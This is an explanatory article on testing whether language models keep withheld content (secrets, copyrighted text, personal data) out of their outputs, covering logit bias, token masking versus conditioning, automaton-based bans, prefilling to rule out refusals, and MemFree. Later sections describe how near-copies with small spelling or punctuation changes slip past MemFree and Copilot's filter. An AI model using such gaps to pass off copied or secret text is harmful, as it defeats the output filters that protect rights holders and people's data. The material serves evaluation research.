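# Testing whether language models keep withheld content out of their outputs under decoding constraints

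## What it means to withhold content, and where a restriction can act

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next from everything written so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models further trained to answer requests. The people who build and operate them often want a model to leave certain things out of its answers, such as the text of a copyrighted novel, a patient's name, a method for making a poison, or the word that other players have to guess in a word game. Withheld content means words, texts and facts like these.

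Developers usually test whether a model withholds content by asking for it and measuring the refusal rate, which is how often the model declines. That rate describes a model that is free to decline. Other tests restrict what the model can write as it generates a response, then check the output for the withheld content, including paraphrases. Understanding these tests requires some knowledge of how a model produces words. In a harmless example that illustrates the process, someone asks a model for the capital of France, and the model must not say "Paris".

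### From probabilities to words

Models read and write in tokens, chunks of text that in English range from a single character to a whole word, according to OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide. GPT-3 has a fixed set of about 50,000 tokens, and capitalization and spaces change which ones represent a word. *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, a post by Latitude, the company behind the text game AI Dungeon, shows that " Paris" with a leading space is one token and "Paris" without the space is another. The rarer lower-case " paris" has no token of its own, so GPT-3 builds it from " par" and "is".

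At each step the model computes a probability for every token in the stock. When Latitude put the question about France to GPT-3, " Paris" came out at 41 percent and the fragment "par" at 13 percent. " France", " The" and " fr" followed with just under 2 percent each, and the remaining 40 percent or so lay scattered over all the other tokens. Once one token is in place, the model reads the lengthened text and computes a fresh set of probabilities for the next position. The probability of a longer string is therefore a product. For the lower-case spelling it is

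P(" paris") = P(" par") × P("is" | " par"),

where the bar means "given that the text already contains".

A language model supplies a whole set of probabilities, and picking one token from the set is a separate decision, as Aboulalaâ (2026) stresses in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. Decoding means making that decision repeatedly, token after token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so in the example it picks " Paris" every time and the prompt always yields the same answer. That answer may not be the most probable text overall, because greedy decoding can pass over an unlikely word that a very likely one would follow, as Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Tokens*.

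Sampling chooses each token at random, weighted by probability. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at random at a line of length one, cut into pieces as long as each token's probability. The dart hits " Paris" in about 41 throws out of 100. The other 59 answers start differently, though some reach Paris a few tokens later ("The capital is Paris"). Operators commonly adjust the line before the throw. Setting a parameter called temperature low enlarges the big pieces and shrinks the small ones. Truncation removes the small pieces, for instance by keeping only the 20 largest, and stretches the rest to fill the line.

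The formula that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities gives every token a value above zero. Training or an instruction can therefore lower the probability of " Paris" to one in a million, but not to zero. Ruling a token out requires changing the probabilities directly. Truncation does this to unlikely tokens, while a ban does it to tokens that someone has chosen for their content.

### Four reasons for leaving something out

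Sometimes the reason for withholding content is an instruction in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. A user may add "do not mention Paris" to the question, or an operator may write it into the system prompt, a set of opening instructions that holds for the whole conversation. Instructions from different parties can clash, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command for instructions from OpenAI, developers who build on its models, and users. An instruction takes little effort to write and lasts only as long as the conversation, but a prompt that forbids a word by name has to contain that word.

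A trained refusal policy is more durable. The developer trains the model to decline certain kinds of request, whoever makes them. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) defines refusals as responses in which a system declines a user's request in order to maintain safety and ethical standards. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) directs OpenAI's models to obey users and developers except in categories that require refusal or "safe completion", an answer that helps only as far as is safe. Such a policy governs a type of request. A model trained to decline geography questions would decline to name the capital of France or the river that runs through Lyon, yet it might write "Paris" in a love story. Models also decline for reasons unrelated to policy. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), which covers models that answer questions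 about images, separates refusals on grounds of safety from those for lack of evidence and those that give no clear reason, a distinction that affects how one scores refusals.

A blocklist is an explicit collection of texts or strings to withhold, which someone outside the model keeps and can extend. Copyright is the usual motive. In *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) imagine owners submitting works that a model should not reproduce, either word for word or in closely similar form. Copyright protects wording but not facts, so by their standard a good takedown method stops the model from reproducing a news article while still letting it report what happened.

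Unlearning has the most demanding aim, which is to make a model behave, through further training, as if it had never seen certain data. Requests for it come from people who want their personal details erased and owners of copyrighted work, among others. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) use as their standard of comparison a model retrained from scratch on everything except that data. Exact unlearning must give the same distribution of trained models as this retraining would, and matching its answers to a finite set of prompts is not enough. Since retraining a large model is often too expensive, *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) also distinguishes approximate methods, which aim only for partial removal.

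For a fact such as the French capital, even the standard is hard to define. Xu and colleagues note that a fact may derive from records nobody can identify, and no one could list every page from which a model might have learned that Paris is the capital. They also warn that a refusal does not establish removal. A model trained on nothing that mentioned Paris would have no basis for refusing the question. It would guess, perhaps "Lyon", or answer "I don't know". The answer "I cannot discuss that city" shows that the model can still identify the city.

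The reason for withholding content thus determines what counts as a leak, meaning an output that conveys the withheld content by some stated criterion. The answer "the city with the Eiffel Tower" complies with an instruction that forbids the word "Paris" and with a blocklist of guidebook sentences, but it is a failure for a model that has supposedly unlearned the capital of France. Anyone reporting that a model did or did not leak has to state whether the criterion was exact wording or meaning.

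### Where a restriction can act

Wang and colleagues divide methods for controlling a model's output into those that act during training and those that act while the model is in use. They sort the second group into prompting, changes to the model's internal state, and decoding. A restriction can also act outside the model, as a filter on the finished text.

A restriction in the prompt changes the model's input but not its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. When an instruction such as "do not mention Paris" works, it lowers the probability of " Paris" at the points where it would otherwise appear. Training changes the parameters, so its effect carries over to every later conversation. Refusal policies and unlearning both normally rely on training.

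A restriction can act while the model runs by altering its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token between reading the prompt and producing probabilities. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) do this for Taboo, a party game in which a player must describe a word without using certain related words. They look for the pattern in the activations that responds most strongly to a forbidden word, then push the activations away from that pattern as the model writes each token. If the withheld content were the French capital, this method would weaken whatever inside the model corresponds to Paris but leave every token available.

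A restriction at decoding acts on the probabilities after the model has computed them. Mild restrictions only make tokens more or less likely. For example, OpenAI's API has offered logit bias, which raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens. According to OpenAI, the bias can range from −100 to 100, and −100 will usually block a token. When Latitude applied a bias of −1 to " Paris", the token's probability fell from 41 percent to about 20 percent, but it was still the most probable token, so greedy decoding still produced it.

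A decoding constraint is stricter because it makes some outputs impossible, however probable the model's own computation makes them. The simplest is a token mask, which sets the probability of the forbidden tokens to zero and rescales the rest. Other constraints block longer sequences. Wei and colleagues describe MemFree, which checks at each step whether the next token would complete a sequence of words on the blocklist and, if so, moves on to the next most probable token and checks again. The choice of rule matters in the example because masking only the token " Paris" still allows "Paris" without the space and the two fragments that form " paris".

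A filter on finished text checks what the model has written without affecting how it writes. GitHub's programming assistant Copilot has one. According to GitHub, the system compares a suggestion, together with about 150 characters of surrounding code, against an index of public repositories, and either discards a match or shows it with a reference to its origin. GitHub refreshes the index every few months, so the filter can miss newer code. Because such a filter acts after the text is written, a model can write "Paris" before the filter discards the answer. Under a decoding constraint, the model has to continue from the middle of its sentence with some other token.

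The reasons for withholding content and the places where a restriction acts can be combined fairly freely. A blocklist can be applied through a system prompt, a decoding rule, unlearning or a filter, and Wei and colleagues treat the first three as alternative ways to reach the same goal. Refusal also responds to more than training. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* examines instructions, further training and changes to activations as ways of shaping it. An observer who doesn't know the set-up therefore can't tell from the absence of "Paris" in an answer whether the model followed an instruction, refused, had unlearned the content or was prevented from producing the word.

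### Two tests

The banned-output test makes certain strings impossible to write, so their absence from the answer is not evidence about the model. The test can show what the model writes instead. Latitude's post describes a small version. With a strong negative bias on " Paris", GPT-3 wrote " paris" in lower case. After Latitude also suppressed the fragment " par", GPT-3 answered "France is a country".

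Both answers pass a case-sensitive test for the exact wording. Under a test of meaning, the lower-case answer is a leak, while "France is a country" passes because it conveys nothing about the capital. A description such as "the city with the Eiffel Tower" would leak the meaning without containing the banned string. Whether such a substitution is welcome depends on the purpose of the ban. OpenAI recommends logit bias to a recipe writer who owns no pot, because a model that cannot write "pot" may write "saucepan" instead. In that case, the substitute is supposed to preserve the meaning.

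In the refusal-excluded test, the tester leaves the withheld content available but removes refusal from the outputs the model is allowed or offered, then checks whether the model still avoids the content. In one strict version, the model gets a list of cities and can write only the letter in front of one of them. A model told not to reveal the capital of France can then comply only by choosing a wrong city, and a model that doesn't know the capital will still choose Paris some of the time by chance.

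A looser restriction is prefilling, in which the tester writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from them. Anthropic's *Create a Message* reference gives the example of a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the sun, with an answer that already begins "The best answer is (". For the French capital, the prefilled words might be "The capital of France is". The model then can't open with an apology, but it can still finish the sentence with "something I would rather not name", so prefilling discourages a refusal without ruling it out. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, Claude 4.6 and later models return an error when a request ends with a partly written answer, so outside testers have to use older models or models whose parameters they can download and run themselves.

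The two tests block different outputs. When "Paris" is banned, a model can still decline to answer, which reveals little about what it would otherwise have written. The other test rules out refusal but leaves the model free to write "Paris". A model could refuse every time refusal is allowed and still write "Paris" every time it is blocked from refusing, and measuring its refusal rate alone would not reveal this.

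## What a decoding constraint does to the model's output

The banned-output test and the refusal-excluded test both rely on decoding constraints, which change more than the words they remove. In the earlier question about the French capital, suppose the model's first token is "Paris" with probability 0.80, "The" with probability 0.15 and "I" with probability 0.05. If a tester bans "Paris", the probability that the answer begins with "I", as in "I don't know", depends on how the tester enforces the ban.

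### Masking one token at a time

Write p(v | x) for the probability that the model gives to token v after the text x, and A(x) for the set of tokens that the constraint allows at that point. A token mask replaces p with

q(v | x) = p(v | x) / Z(x) if v is in A(x), and 0 otherwise,

where Z(x) is the sum of p(u | x) over all allowed tokens u. In the example Z is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20, so "The" rises to 0.15 / 0.20 = 75 percent and "I" to 25 percent. "The" was three times as likely as "I" before the mask and still is. Z also measures how hard the mask intervenes, since a Z of 0.20 means that the model would have broken the rule at this step four times out of five.

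Many rules apply to the whole text. A grammar is a set of rules that defines which strings are valid, and a schema does the same for data. In JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields, a schema might require a field called "answer" containing one of four letters. To enforce such a rule during writing, the decoder allows token v after text x only if at least one valid text begins with x followed by v. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, in which a parser follows the text as it grows and the mask removes every token after which no valid completion exists. If the answer must be "Lyon", "Nice" or "Marseille" and the model has written "Ly", only tokens that continue towards "Lyon" are allowed. A length limit shrinks this set further, because the completion must also fit into the remaining tokens.

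When the constraint bans a string, the valid texts are all those that do not contain it, and the formula for q is unchanged.

### How masking differs from conditioning

Masking guarantees that the finished text obeys the rule. It does not preserve the relative probabilities that the model gave to the valid texts. Conditioning does preserve them. For a complete text w, the conditioned probability is

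Q(w) = p(w) / (the sum of p over all valid texts) if w is valid, and 0 otherwise.

This is what a tester would get by letting the model answer freely many times and discarding every answer that breaks the rule. Suppose the rule bans the word "Paris" and the model gives 1,000 free answers. The tester discards the 800 that begin with "Paris". Of the 150 that begin with "The", only one in ten, or 15, survive, because most run "The capital of France is Paris". All 50 that begin with "I" survive, because none of them cont​ains "Paris". That leaves 65 answers, of which 50, or 77 percent, begin with "I".

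| First token | Model's own probability | Chance that a free continuation avoids "Paris" | After masking | After conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "The" | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| "I" | 0.05 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.77 |

Park and colleagues put the difference into one formula. Conditioning chooses each token in proportion to

p(v | x) × c(xv),

where c(xv) is the probability that the model, continuing freely from x and v, ends up with a valid text. They call c the expected future grammaticality; the table's third column gives its values for the example. Masking uses the same formula with a cruder c, which equals 1 whenever a valid completion exists at all, however unlikely. "The" therefore counts as fully acceptable at the first step, although nine out of ten of its continuations run into the ban.

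Those continuations still occur, but when the model reaches the end of "The capital of France is", the mask intervenes again and the model has to finish the sentence some other way. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, show that masking divides the probability of a complete answer by the product of all the Z values along that answer's path. Suppose the ban takes effect at just one later point on each path that starts with "The", and Z is 0.1 there. Masking then multiplies the probability of each surviving "The" answer by 1 / (0.20 × 0.1) = 50, but that of each "I" answer by only 1 / 0.20 = 5. Conditioning multiplies both by the same factor, about 15. Compared with conditioning, masking therefore favours answers that reach a point where the banned word was likely and then continue with a different word.

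Park and colleagues observed the effect in a real model. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, and without a constraint, about 90 percent of its strings did. They then imposed a grammar that accepts every five-digit string starting with 1 but only 00000 among those starting with 0. The share of strings ending in 1 fell to 30 percent. At the first step, the model gave 0 and 1 roughly equal probability, and the mask allowed both. After a first 0, the grammar allowed only 00000, a string the model had given a tiny probability. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) simplifies the case to a model that gives all 17 valid strings equal probability. Masking then produces 00000 with probability 1/2, compared with 1/17 under conditioning.

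Exact conditioning is possible but takes a lot of computation. Rejection sampling, which discards invalid answers, takes about 15 draws for each usable answer in the Paris example, and far more where the model almost always breaks the rule. Computing c directly requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which *GrammarRL* (2026) calls generally impractical, so several methods approximate c instead. Park and colleagues propose ASAp, which starts as an ordinary mask and samples repeatedly. After each sample, it works backwards through the text, measures how much probability the mask removed at each point, and lowers the weight of the tokens that led there. For example, after one sample of "The capital of France is", ASAp would reduce the weight of "The" on the next attempt.

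ASAp converges to the conditioned distribution if it runs long enough, but 2,000 samples were often too few. Park and colleagues tested it with Mistral-7B on 36 problems in program writing and sentence parsing. On one programming problem, ASAp produced a correct program in 1,588 samples and plain masking in 12. On another, where ASAp converged slowly, it produced a correct program in 69 samples and plain masking in 363. Later methods trade speed against accuracy differently. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) compares methods by how far they backtrack after the model hits a forbidden token. Plain masking goes back to just before the error, and ASAp returns to the start of the text. The paper's own method returns to a randomly chosen earlier point, most often a recent one where the model was uncertain. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses Markov chain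 Monte Carlo, which draws a chain of samples, each depending on the one before. Every sample obeys the constraint, and the chain converges to the conditioned distribution.

In a banned-output test, masked output therefore does not show which of the remaining answers the model prefers. Among the model's own Paris-free answers, those beginning with "I" outnumber the others by more than three to one, but three out of four masked answers begin with "The". A tester who sees only the masked answers might wrongly conclude that the model prefers attempting an answer to declining. Greedy decoding hides the model's preference completely, because under the mask it selects "The" every time. The tester may then take "The capital of France is Lyon" for ignorance, or "The capital of France is the City of Light" for a deliberate leak, when the mask led the model to start a sentence that it could no longer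 finish in the usual way.

Conditioning is also a limited measure of preference. It measures what the model writes when it happens to avoid the word, in response to a prompt that does not mention a ban. A model told to avoid the word may behave differently.

### How bans are built, and what they miss

A tester usually wants to ban a word, but masking the token "Paris" leaves pieces such as "Par" and "is" available, as GPT-3's lower-case answer showed. Five letters can be split into consecutive pieces in 16 ways, counting the unsplit word, and a model can produce the word through any split whose pieces are all available tokens. A model rarely builds the word from smaller pieces on its own, but rescaling makes this more likely once the whole-word token is masked. Banning the pieces as well would block too much other text, since "Par" also begins "Parliament" and "is" is among the most common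 words in English.

A better ban applies to the text that the tokens spell. Machine translation systems have long done this within beam search, which keeps several partial translations and extends the most probable ones. *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) describes the ban as filtering out any candidate that would introduce a listed word or phrase. The filter blocks the listed form however it is split into tokens, but a ban on "buy" still allows "bought".

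*Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* compares methods that ban expressions during decoding with methods that teach the model the ban through altered training data. It tests them on paraphrasing and on correcting translations after feedback. With both kinds of method, the model could still produce a banned expression in a changed form, often with a different ending. One proposed remedy was to train the model with stems, the parts of words that remain when the endings are removed, so that it would use its knowledge of word forms to extend the ban to all of them. This helped somewhat, but the problem persisted in many cases. Stem bans can also be applied during decoding, but Candussio and colleagues note that they sometimes block harmless tokens that share a root with a forbidden word.

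To forbid a string wherever it might occur, a decoder has to track how much of the string the model has already written. A finite automaton can do this by reading text one character at a time and storing only which of a fixed number of states it is in. For "Paris", six states are enough, numbered 0 to 5 for how many letters of the word the latest characters match. After "Par", the automaton is in state 3. An "i" moves it to state 4, a capital "P" moves it back to state 1 because a new "Paris" may be starting, and any other character returns it to state 0. The ban forbids state 5 because the word is complete there.

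Before each token, the decoder runs every candidate through the automaton from the current state and masks those that would reach state 5 along the way. From state 3, the token "is" would reach state 5 and is masked, but "liament" leads back to state 0 and stays available. The six states cover all 16 spellings without blocking "Par" or "is" elsewhere. Running the whole vocabulary through the automaton at every step takes time, so some software does this work in advance. *Fast, High-Fidelity LLM Decoding with Regex Constraints* explains how the program Outlines converts an automaton that reads characters into one that reads tokens.

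Automata can also handle patterns that match too many strings to list. A regular expression is a notation for a pattern of characters, such as "sixteen digits in groups of four", and software can turn it into an automaton. *Constrained Decoding for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* applies this idea to personal data. Its method checks a moving window of the latest text for patterns such as email addresses, credit card numbers and US social security numbers, and masks tokens to block such data before the model writes it.

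The effect of a ban depends on the exact pattern it matches. A case-insensitive ban on "paris" also blocks "comparison", which contains those five letters. Restricting the ban to whole words allows "comparison" again, but also "Parisian". An automaton for the whole-word ban has to permit the five letters and forbid a space or full stop after them. A model that has written "Paris" must then continue into a longer word, and the output names the city anyway. A tester who reports only that the model could not write "Paris" omits the matching rule that determines which of these outputs were possible.

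### Side effects on ordinary tasks

Constraints also affect performance on tasks where there is nothing to withhold. Two studies measured this effect and disagree about its cause.

Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, tested eleven openly available models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Five were base models, trained only to continue text, and six were further trained to follow instructions. In one task, based on the SQuAD dataset, a model reads a passage and answers a question about it. Each model saw nine worked examples and used greedy decoding to answer once in free text and once under a constraint that forced the answer into a JSON field. An answer counted as right if it contained the correct words. The percentages of right answers were as follows.

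| Model family | Instruction-tuned, free | Instruction-tuned, JSON | Base, free | Base, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 75.1 | 72.7 | 42.5 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek | 68.2 | 56.9 | 75.9 | 53.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 67.6 | 57.2 | 75.4 | 58.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 81.1 | 73.7 | 64.7 | 71.5 |
| OLMo-7B | 59.4 | 50.6 | 72.0 | 38.0 |
| Phi-3 | 72.8 | 63.2 | not tested | not tested |

All six instruction-tuned models lost accuracy under the constraint, by 2 to 11 percentage points. Only two of the five base models benefited on this task, and OLMo lost 34 points, although Schall and de Melo conclude that base models often benefit.

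The study also covers multiple-choice questions, which resemble the strict form of the refusal-excluded test. Schall and de Melo imitated a constraint by starting each answer with the opening characters of a JSON field and comparing the probabilities of the options. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, the tuned Mistral scored about the same with and without the JSON opening, at 60 and 61 percent. They describe such tasks as fairly stable and name Phi-3 as the exception, since it scored 67 percent without the opening and 55 with it. But the tuned Llama3 fell further in their results, from 54 to 41 percent. A few characters of formatting can therefore lower a model's score by more than ten points, even on questions where it has nothing to withhold.

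Schall and de Melo argue that the mask causes the losses by pushing a model away from its usual phrasing and toward less probable tokens. When the free answer was right and the constrained one wrong, the first token of the answer had a lower probability under the constraint. This is weak evidence that the mask is the cause, because a free answer often opens with a routine, predictable phrase, while the first token inside the JSON field is already part of the answer itself. The two conditions also used different prompts, which Schall and de Melo selected separately for each model, task and decoding method.

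Another of their experiments shows how much the prompt matters. They kept the JSON constraint but gave the models the prompt written for free text. The base Mistral's score fell from 71.5 percent to 4.6, and the tuned OLMo's from 50.6 to 17.4. The tuned Llama3's score hardly changed, and Phi-3's rose from 63.2 to 70.0. A banned-output test is similar if the mask enforces a ban that the prompt doesn't mention.

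Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters with and without a decoding mask, keeping the prompt and expected output format the same. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names. In the cleanest comparison, the model reasoned in free text, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, extracted the final answer from the same reasoning with and without a mask that permitted exactly four letters. For the six models whose results they list, the mask raised accuracy by 3 to 6 points when the answer was plain text and by 1 to 3 points when it was JSON. They report that masking also did at least as well as free decoding under the other ways they tried of combining reasoning and formatting, and they attribute the losses in earlier work to mismatched prompts and formats.

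Holding the prompt fixed isolates the effect of the mask, unlike Schall and de Melo's main comparison. The gains still need careful interpretation, because the mask in the extraction comparison acted on the model that copied out the answer, after the reasoning was complete. The mask also supplied information by excluding answers with three or five letters, which are certainly wrong. Nguyen and colleagues found that rules that exclude impossible answers produced gains of up to 17.4 percent, which were more consistent than the gains from rules about format alone. The studies also score answers differently. Schall and de Melo accept a correct phrase in the middle of a rambling reply, whereas Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer as wrong if their software cannot extract it in the required format. The second method favours masking because masking prevents formatting errors.

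Nguyen and colleagues also prove that masking cannot reduce the probability of the right answer if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the constraint permits that answer. This follows from the division by Z described above, because dividing by a number between 0 and 1 can't make a probability smaller. Mixtral's fall from 90 to 30 percent is consistent with the proof. Most of the strings Mixtral generated without the constraint ended in 1 but broke the grammar in some other way, such as having the wrong length, and these count as failures in the proof.

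A banned-output test fails the proof's main condition whenever the banned string is the right answer. If the model can't output "Paris", its accuracy on the question about France drops to zero and the probability moves to other answers, most of them wrong or evasive. Apart from a preliminary experiment with prohibited content, neither study examined constraints that remove a model's most probable answer. Their results are more relevant to the refusal-excluded test, where the model can still give the true answer and the constraint controls its form.

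Forcing a model to begin with set words, as prefilling does, had mixed effects. When Nguyen and colleagues made models begin with "Let's think step by step", accuracy on mathematics problems generally rose, but Qwen3.5-4B did 6.6 percent worse on problems from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition. Forcing a very short answer is a more basic limit, because a model that may write only one token has a single step in which to compute it. *CRANE* (2025) proves that under such a constraint a model cannot solve certain yes-or-no problems that it could solve by writing out intermediate steps, unless a widely held assumption in the theory of computation is false. One such problem is determining whether a route connects two points in a network. A wrong letter in a multiple-choice test may therefore mean that the question needed more steps than the format allowed.

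### Harmless items under the same constraint

A tester can separate these effects from withholding by running the same constraint on items that the model has no reason to withhold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model names the right capital in 90 percent of free answers. When it must answer with a single letter, it picks the right city for 60 percent of the capitals it was not told to keep secret and 55 percent of those it was. The letter format then accounts for 30 points of the 35-point drop, and the instruction to keep secrets for about 5. Without the comparison, the tester could attribute all 35 points to the instruction.

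In a banned-output test, the harmless counterpart bans a word that the model has not been asked to withhold. If the withheld word is "Paris", the tester can ask for the capital of Italy and ban "Rome". If the model writes "Lyon" when "Paris" is banned as often as it writes "Milan" when "Rome" is banned, the wrong city is not evidence that it was concealing "Paris". The same comparison is needed for descriptions. If "the City of Light" replaces "Paris" as often as "the Eternal City" replaces "Rome", both substitutions may be ordinary effects of banning the most probable word, though "the City of Light" still conveys the withheld content.

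The constraint has to act about as strongly on the harmless items as on the withheld ones. Banning "Rome" where the model would have written it 80 percent of the time is a fair comparison for the ban on "Paris" in the example, but banning a word with a probability of 1 percent would leave the answer almost unchanged. Testers with access to the model's probabilities can check this by comparing Z wherever the mask intervenes. The prompts should also match, including whether they mention the constraint, because the base Mistral fell from 71.5 to 4.6 percent when only the prompt changed.

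## Excluding a string and excluding what it says

A model banned from writing the string "Paris" can still write "the City of Light". Longer texts leave more room for rewording. Suppose a company's internal memo contains this sentence, which the company wants a model to withhold: "The Leeds factory will close on 3 March, and 240 workers will lose their jobs." A tester could hold the model's output to any of three standards.

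The exact-wording standard is the easiest to meet. It forbids copying more than a set number of words in a row, such as nine. The close-paraphrase standard also forbids versions that keep most of the wording and order but change some spelling, punctuation or vocabulary. The information standard forbids any output from which a reader could learn what the withheld sentence reports, however it is worded.

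| Output | Exact wording | Close paraphrase | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Leeds factory will close on 3rd March and 240 workers will lose their jobs." | passes | fails | fails |
| "By early spring the company will have no plant in Leeds, and some 240 people will be out of work." | passes | passes | fails |
| "The Leeds factory will open on 3 March, and 240 workers will start their jobs." | passes | fails | passes |
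| "The company runs factories in several cities." | passes | passes | passes |

The first output nearly copies the memo, but the longest run of words they share is only eight. The second reveals the closure and the number of jobs but states the date less precisely. A tester who applies the information standard therefore has to list the facts and decide how precisely an output must state each one before it counts as a leak. The third output keeps most of the wording but says the opposite of the memo's news, so a near-copy doesn't always leak the information.

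The second output succeeds if the memo is withheld for copyright reasons, but fails completely if the closure is a secret. The game Taboo reverses the standard for secrets, because the player is supposed to convey the meaning.

### Blocking long copied sequences

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues introduced MemFree, the decoding rule that blocks sequences on a list, in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022). They built it to show that a filter can stop almost all verbatim copying and still let memorised text through. Their list contained 10-grams, which are runs of 10 consecutive tokens.

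The list has to cover a training set of hundreds of gigabytes and answer within milliseconds, so MemFree stores it in a Bloom filter. This is a long row of bits that all start at zero. To add a 10-gram, the software runs it through several hash functions, each of which converts it into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to one. To look up a 10-gram, it computes the same positions. If any bit there is still zero, the 10-gram is certainly not on the list. If all are one, it probably is, although other entries may have set those bits by coincidence. The filter therefore never misses a listed sequence but sometimes blocks an unlisted one. For a false-alarm rate f, it needs

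−ln f / (ln 2)²

bits per entry, or about 10 bits when f is 1 percent, the rate that Ippolito and colleagues used.

The filter took up 1.6 gigabytes. It held only the 10-grams that occur ten or more times in the training data, because models are most likely to memorise repeated text. A filter with every 10-gram would have needed 40.5 gigabytes.

Ippolito and colleagues tested MemFree on four openly available GPT-Neo models, ranging from 125 million to 6 billion parameters. The models were trained on the Pile, a public text collection, so the experimenters knew what was in the training data. They took 30,000 passages of 150 tokens from the Pile and grouped them by how often they occur there. The model received the first 50 tokens of each passage and generated 50 more using greedy decoding. The largest model reproduced more than 12,000 passages word for word without the filter, but only 4 with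 it. Those 4 occur fewer than ten times in the Pile, so they were missing from the filter's list.

The filter prevented nearly all verbatim copying. To look for near-copies, Ippolito and colleagues compared each continuation with the original using BLEU and edit distance. BLEU, a machine translation score from 0 to 1, measures how many of the output's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences also occur in the reference text. Edit distance counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, here divided by the length of the longer text. With MemFree on, the average BLEU score stayed near 0.6 at all four model sizes. Ippolito and colleagues consider this a real reduction because the larger models came much closer to the originals without the filter. But many individual continuations were still near-copies, some of which differed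 from the original by a spelling mistake, an altered space or comma, or "&" in place of "and".

Such small changes are enough because the filter blocks only exact runs of ten tokens. After the model writes one token that differs from the original, the next nine can match exactly before the filter has to intervene again. A text can therefore match its source in nine tokens out of ten without containing a forbidden sequence. Consistent with this, the filter intervened most often at the first token and around the tenth, and most continuations needed fewer than five changes in 50 tokens. The changes don't require any intent to evade the filter. When the mask removes the most probable token, greedy decoding picks the next most probable one, which after a memorised passage is often another spelling of the same word. In 0.16 percent of cases, the filter made the output noticeably more similar to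 the original than it would otherwise have been.

Filters on finished text had the same weakness. With the filter in GitHub's Copilot switched on, the model still produced memorised code that differed from the original only in capitalisation, white space or small errors. Ordinary changes to the style of the input also got memorised code past the filter, because the model carried those changes over into its answer.

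Ippolito and colleagues counted a continuation as memorised if its BLEU score exceeded 0.75. In output without any filter, this criterion found up to twice as many memorised passages as exact matching did. They chose the cut-off by reading examples. In the main text, they warn that it may count both too many and too few cases, and that a human reader might not recognise every one as a copy. In an appendix, however, they report that every example they inspected above 0.75 was unambiguously memorised, as were some below it. If the appendix is right, the cut-off mostly misses copies rather than adding false ones, and the count is a lower bound. The average score of 0.6 under MemFree doesn't show how many continuations passed 0.75, since a mixture of near-copies and unrelated text could produce the same average.

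### Protecting the wording while keeping the facts

Ippolito and colleagues measured only how much wording survived the filter. CoTaEval, the benchmark that Wei and colleagues built for copyright takedowns, also measures how many of the facts survive. A model receives the opening of a blocklisted CNN news article or book chapter and continues it, and eight measures compare the continuation with the original. Two detect exact matches, five near-duplicates, and one similar meaning. Separate questions test whether the model can still give the facts in the news articles.

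The benchmark covers two situations. In the first, the model has memorised the articles, because Wei and colleagues trained Llama2-7B-chat on them for three passes. In the second, the article is in the prompt, as when a chatbot searches the web before it answers.

The study tested several kinds of protection. A system prompt told the model not to reproduce copyrighted text. MemFree blocked any run of six tokens that appeared in the blocklisted texts. A cruder method added random noise to the scores of the most probable tokens. R-CAD retrieved the blocklisted passage closest to the current text, computed the model's token scores with that passage in its context, and subtracted them from the ordinary scores. Four unlearning methods changed the model itself. Gradient ascent trained the model to do worse on the blocklisted articles. Gradient difference combined this with normal training on other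 articles, and KL minimisation with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on other articles. Preference optimisation trained the model to answer "I don't know".

The results for memorised news articles were as follows. The win rate is the chance that a method beats another randomly chosen method on a randomly chosen article and similarity measure. The scores for facts run from 0 to 100 and measure how many words the model's answers share with the correct ones. Speed is relative to the unprotected model.

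| Method | Win rate against copying (%) | Facts from blocklisted articles | Facts from other articles | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.6 | 40.5 | 40.6 | 1.00 |
| System prompt | 54.1 | 33.4 | 33.0 | 1.00 |
| Random noise | 28.9 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.99 |
| MemFree | 24.8 | 36.2 | 37.9 | 0.94 |
| R-CAD | 41.7 | 40.5 | 40.6 | 0.53 |
| Gradient ascent | 30.3 | 26.9 | 25.8 | 1.00 |
| Gradient difference | 64.1 | 16.9 | 16.2 | 1.00 |
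| KL minimisation | 61.4 | 16.9 | 15.9 | 1.00 |
| Preference optimisation | 66.2 | 28.3 | 24.7 | 1.00 |

No method did well on everything. Three of the unlearning methods reduced copying most, but they lowered the model's score on the blocklisted facts by 30 to 58 percent. Finding workable settings for each method also took about 30 hours of computing on a graphics processor, which the speed column leaves out. MemFree preserved most of the facts but reduced copying only slightly. R-CAD nearly halved the speed because it runs the model twice. Its score for facts also depended on the test questions not triggering the look-up. When Wei and colleagues supplied the matching article every time, the score fell from 40.5 to 5.7.

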